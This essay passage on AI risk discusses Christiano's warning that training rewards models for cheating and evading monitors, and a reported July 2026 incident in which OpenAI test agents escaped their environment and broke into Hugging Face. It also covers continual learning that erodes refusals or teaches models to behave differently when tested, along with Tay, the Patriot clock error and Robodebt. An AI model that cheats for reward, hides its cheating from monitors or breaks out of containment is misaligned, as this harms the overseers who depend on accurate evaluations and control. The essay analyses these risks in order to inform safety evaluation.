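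Christiano traces the danger to training. Developers reward models for high scores, and the models learn to pursue them, even by cheating or lying. Punishing the cheating can make it worse. Suppose a task is worth 1 point and an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, for an average of 0.4 points. Cheating gets the point 90% of the time, but a monitor catches it in 20% of attempts and deducts a point, so cheating averages 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. If a better monitor catches 60% of attempts, cheating averages only 0.3, less than honest work. But if the model finds a way of cheating that the new monitor catches only 20% of the time, the average returns to 0.7. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that such training can lead a model to treat safety rules as obstacles.

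The main event behind the warning took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared channel, and that about 700 took part in the attack. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, the episode followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

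Some learning probably happened during the attack. An agent that reads about another's discovery can use it straight away, without any change to its weights, so the shared channel may have made the group much more effective. But if Christiano is right, the agents' readiness to break in for a good score came from training. The rapid growth in ability that he fears also comes from training new models, increasingly with AI doing the research, so his warning would still stand if every released model had fixed weights. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of his examples of this growth, a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by November they did about 40%. He doesn't think learning in use is irrelevant, and his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi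 covers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, includes a part on how good a superintelligence would be at learning from real-world experience.

Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any figure is a subjective opinion. His own is "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he hopes the odds are much lower because he doesn't expect them to do that. Infobae notes that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. There is strong evidence that training can produce models that cheat for a score, but much weaker evidence for the three-year date, which depends on how fast abilities grow and whether developers' corrections work. Gray Swan's low figures for the newest models suggest that some corrections do work. Christiano could reply that a model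 that had learned to cheat without being noticed would produce the same low figures, and a benchmark can rule this out only if its monitor catches all cheating.

### Wang's argument against superintelligence

Warnings like this often use the word "superintelligence", which Wang thinks makes sense only under some definitions of intelligence. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can keep adding to their set while the human set stays roughly the same, so they will eventually be more intelligent than people. Wang instead defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, a principle that animals and early AI systems may follow only in part. Under this definition, a machine that follows the principle fully has the same kind of intelligence as a person, and there is no higher kind.

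He adds that engineers could build such a machine only after they had understood the principle. The machine might then beat people at certain problems, but it would remain comprehensible because it would still follow rules its builders knew. He says that beings based on some entirely different principle beyond human comprehension would be better called "artificial gods", and that there is no use in discussing them. He also sees nothing to discuss in the idea that an AI could improve its own intelligence, unless somebody first explains what "improving intelligence" means.

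The argument is less reassuring than it seems. A person can understand how a chess program looks ahead and still lose to it every time. Wang's program, NARS, may never solve a problem the same way twice, so knowing its inference rules wouldn't let him predict what it will do after years of experience. He also accepts that intelligence comes in degrees and that one system can adapt more efficiently than another. A machine that adapted a thousand times as fast as any person would therefore be far more intelligent by his measure, even if nobody called it a difference in kind.

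The developers of today's language models also trained large networks without first understanding the principles behind them, and then studied what the networks could do. Wang can answer that these models aren't intelligent in his sense. That answer is consistent, but excluding the models from the argument doesn't make them safer. Christiano's description of a takeover mentions goals and the power to resist, and doesn't require the systems to meet any definition of intelligence.

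### Learning after the test

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to pick up the style of young Americans by talking to them. Within a day, users had got it to post racist remarks and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, then a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote that the company had run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had overlooked the kind of attack that some users coordinated.

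The evidence only partly supports the usual account that Tay learned to be racist. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because they came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed after a certain phrase. Microsoft never published a full account of what caused the rest. Tay is still a good early example of a product that behaved well in its developer's tests and very differently once the public could influence it.

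*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) addresses the general problem. Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it, so the evaluators' report describes the model that people will use. If the model's weights keep changing after release, the model in use gradually stops matching the report.

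The initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, it learns from every suggestion that users accept or reject. Some users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss software flaws, so within six months CodeBot has learned far more about exploiting such flaws than it had when it was tested. It may also become less likely to refuse. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal, and 990 of them have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot gives in, all 1,000 are satisfied, including the ten planning an attack. Feedback based on satisfaction would never penalize giving in, so CodeBot would refuse less and less often, even though nobody set out to corrupt it.

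Catastrophic forgetting could have the same effect. A model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so new training that overwrites old skills can overwrite refusals too. Testing the model continuously would help, but the initiative warns that the tests would then become part of the experience the model learns from. The model might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

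The initiative treats notes and saved conversations as a different and easier problem, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, applies the argument more widely, including to systems that change only through the current conversation or stored notes, since these too can come to behave differently from the version that evaluators saw. Models already lose accuracy in very long conversations, and users can sometimes wear down their refusals over many turns. The two positions are compatible, because notes make damage easier to repair but don't prevent it.

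The evidence about lasting changes to weights is mostly indirect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite cases in which developers deliberately retrained a model and got side effects. In one, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In another, training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them behave badly in general. Such effects can occur without user feedback, but a system that learns continually from feedback has more opportunities to develop them, and its developer has less chance to catch them before customers do.

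The initiative thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Cursor's Composer, the programming model that learns from its users, is a partial exception. Cursor tests each new version before releasing it, so evaluation can keep up with learning when a company updates its model in batches and gives everyone the same version. The argument is much stronger for systems that learn separately from each customer, because a company with a million customers would have a million different systems to test.

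### Evaluating a path instead of a moment

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how a system's behaviour develops over time. Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system through long series of simulated sessions, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At intervals they would pause the learning, test what each copy could do and what it tended to do, and then resume it. The results would show roughly which capabilities and tendencies the system could develop, and how easily.

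The developer would also use the records to train a second program that forecasts changes in the system. Given the system's current state and the requests it is about to receive, this program would estimate, for example, the chance that the system will soon start helping with cyberattacks. The developer could then pause the learning or go back to an earlier version before that happens.

Such forecasts might fail, as weather forecasts do, because small differences in the starting state can grow quickly. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by one part in a million, and the difference doubles with every session. After 20 sessions it is about a million times larger, and the copies may have little in common. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. If the difference halved with every session instead, long forecasts would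 be easy. Nobody knows which case is typical of language-model agents.

A system might also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour. Even if a thousand simulated histories all end in a harmless pattern, an unusual series of requests could still lead to a harmful one. An evaluator needs only one bad history to demonstrate the danger, but can't rule it out however many histories they simulate. Ordinary safety testing has the same weakness, but it is worse here because the number of possible histories grows with every session.

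Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also want developers to choose forms of learning that are easier to predict. A system could learn only for as long as forecasts remain reliable, or stop learning automatically when they no longer are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests similar limits, such as a new evaluation whenever a model differs from the tested version by a certain amount, and a log of everything it has learned. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, which could reveal damage before the behaviour changes, but concedes that researchers don't yet have the tools for this. These are all proposals, and their value depends on experiments that evaluators have barely begun.

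Wang also thinks that regulators should treat systems whose design determines their behavior differently from systems that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience after they start to run. Testing the second kind before release may reveal little about how they will behave later.

### Systems that fail because they can't change

Keeping a system fixed also has dangers, because the world changes after the system is tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a frozen CodeBot that has no information about software published since its training and repeats a mistake that users have corrected a hundred times. These flaws are only annoying until someone discovers a security hole in software that CodeBot often recommends. CodeBot would then keep recommending it to every customer until its developer stepped in.

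A program that did not learn contributed to 28 deaths in the Gulf War. The US Army's Patriot missile system counted time in tenths of a second, and its computer stored one tenth as a binary number that was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. The designers expected crews to move a battery after a few hours, too soon for the error to matter. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3.6 million tenths of a second. Its clock was wrong by 3.6 million × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. An incoming Scud missile travelled more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. The missile hit a barracks the day before corrected software arrived.

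A program that compared its predictions with its radar data might have corrected the error by itself. But it might also have learned something false from a week of confusing signals, a risk few armies would want to take in combat. People have to notice when conditions have changed for a fixed system and react in time, while with a system that learns, they have to notice when it has learned the wrong thing.

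### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency caused enormous harm with a program that relied on simple division. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015, the agency began automating its checks for overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The tax office's figures often covered a whole year. If the two sets of figures didn't match and the person didn't supply better information, the program divided the tax office's figure evenly among the year's fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt. Critics called the scheme Robodebt.

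Suppose, with simplified rules, that an unemployed person gets $500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
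| Correct benefit for those earnings | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Debt for each fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it is likely to go wrong for people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year.

Staff had used averaging before, but they had normally contacted employers to check what had happened. The automated scheme instead required recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It also raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million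 from 381,000 of them.

In 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

The averaging program wasn't intelligent by any of the main definitions. It never changed, it acquired no skills, and the best way to predict what it would do was to read the rule. Part of the danger came from the officials and ministers who chose the rule and kept it in use after people had complained, so nobody could have judged the danger by examining the software alone. But the software contributed too, because without it the agency could hardly have sent out so many demands, and an employee working out each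 debt by hand might have noticed that the woman in the example had been out of work.

The Commission's recommendations on technology don't depend on whether a system is intelligent. The Commission wanted a common legal framework for automated decisions, an easy way for people to have those decisions reviewed, explanations in plain language, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. These measures would have covered Robodebt, a kind of program that would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act.

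Robodebt also differs from the catastrophe that Christiano fears in that the program couldn't hide what it was doing or resist being switched off. It harmed people for four years because the officials who could have stopped it let it continue. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Days later it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and it eventually repaid the money.

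### Which properties predict which harm

These cases differ too much to sort with a single label. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and permissions it has. Adding scale and change during use gives five properties that people can examine without agreeing on what intelligence is.

| Property | What it helps to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
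| Capability | How much a system could achieve against people's wishes, or for someone who misuses it | Agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Goals | Whether it will exploit a flawed measure, overstep its task or hide what it did | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Access | Whether a bad output stays on a screen or moves money, files or machines | A programming agent with a company's passwords |
| Scale | How many people one mistake reaches before somebody stops it | Robodebt |
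| Change in use | Whether the tests still describe the system, and whether it can cope with new conditions | Tay, and the Patriot system for the lack of it |

Some properties matter mainly in combination. A model that tends to cheat but can't reach the internet will mostly produce bad test results. A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would need capability, goals and access together, so removing any one should prevent it. Access looks like the easiest to remove, but it isn't independent of capability, because a very capable system can sometimes gain access that nobody gave it. The agents in July got out of an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them in.

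The word "intelligent" is somewhat useful for predicting that kind of catastrophe. A system that succeeds at many kinds of task is harder to stop than one that only plans routes, because it can respond when people try to block it. McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's therefore identify a property that matters for this risk. But neither definition would have helped predict Robodebt, and neither helps predict whether a capable model will tell the truth about its work.

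The list also leaves out how easily people can challenge a system's decisions, since that depends on the institution around the system. An official who has to approve the benefits-eligibility engine could usefully ask how many claims it decides in a week, whether it can stop a payment before a person has looked at the case, and what happens to an applicant who no longer has the payslips. The official would learn little by asking whether the engine is intelligent.
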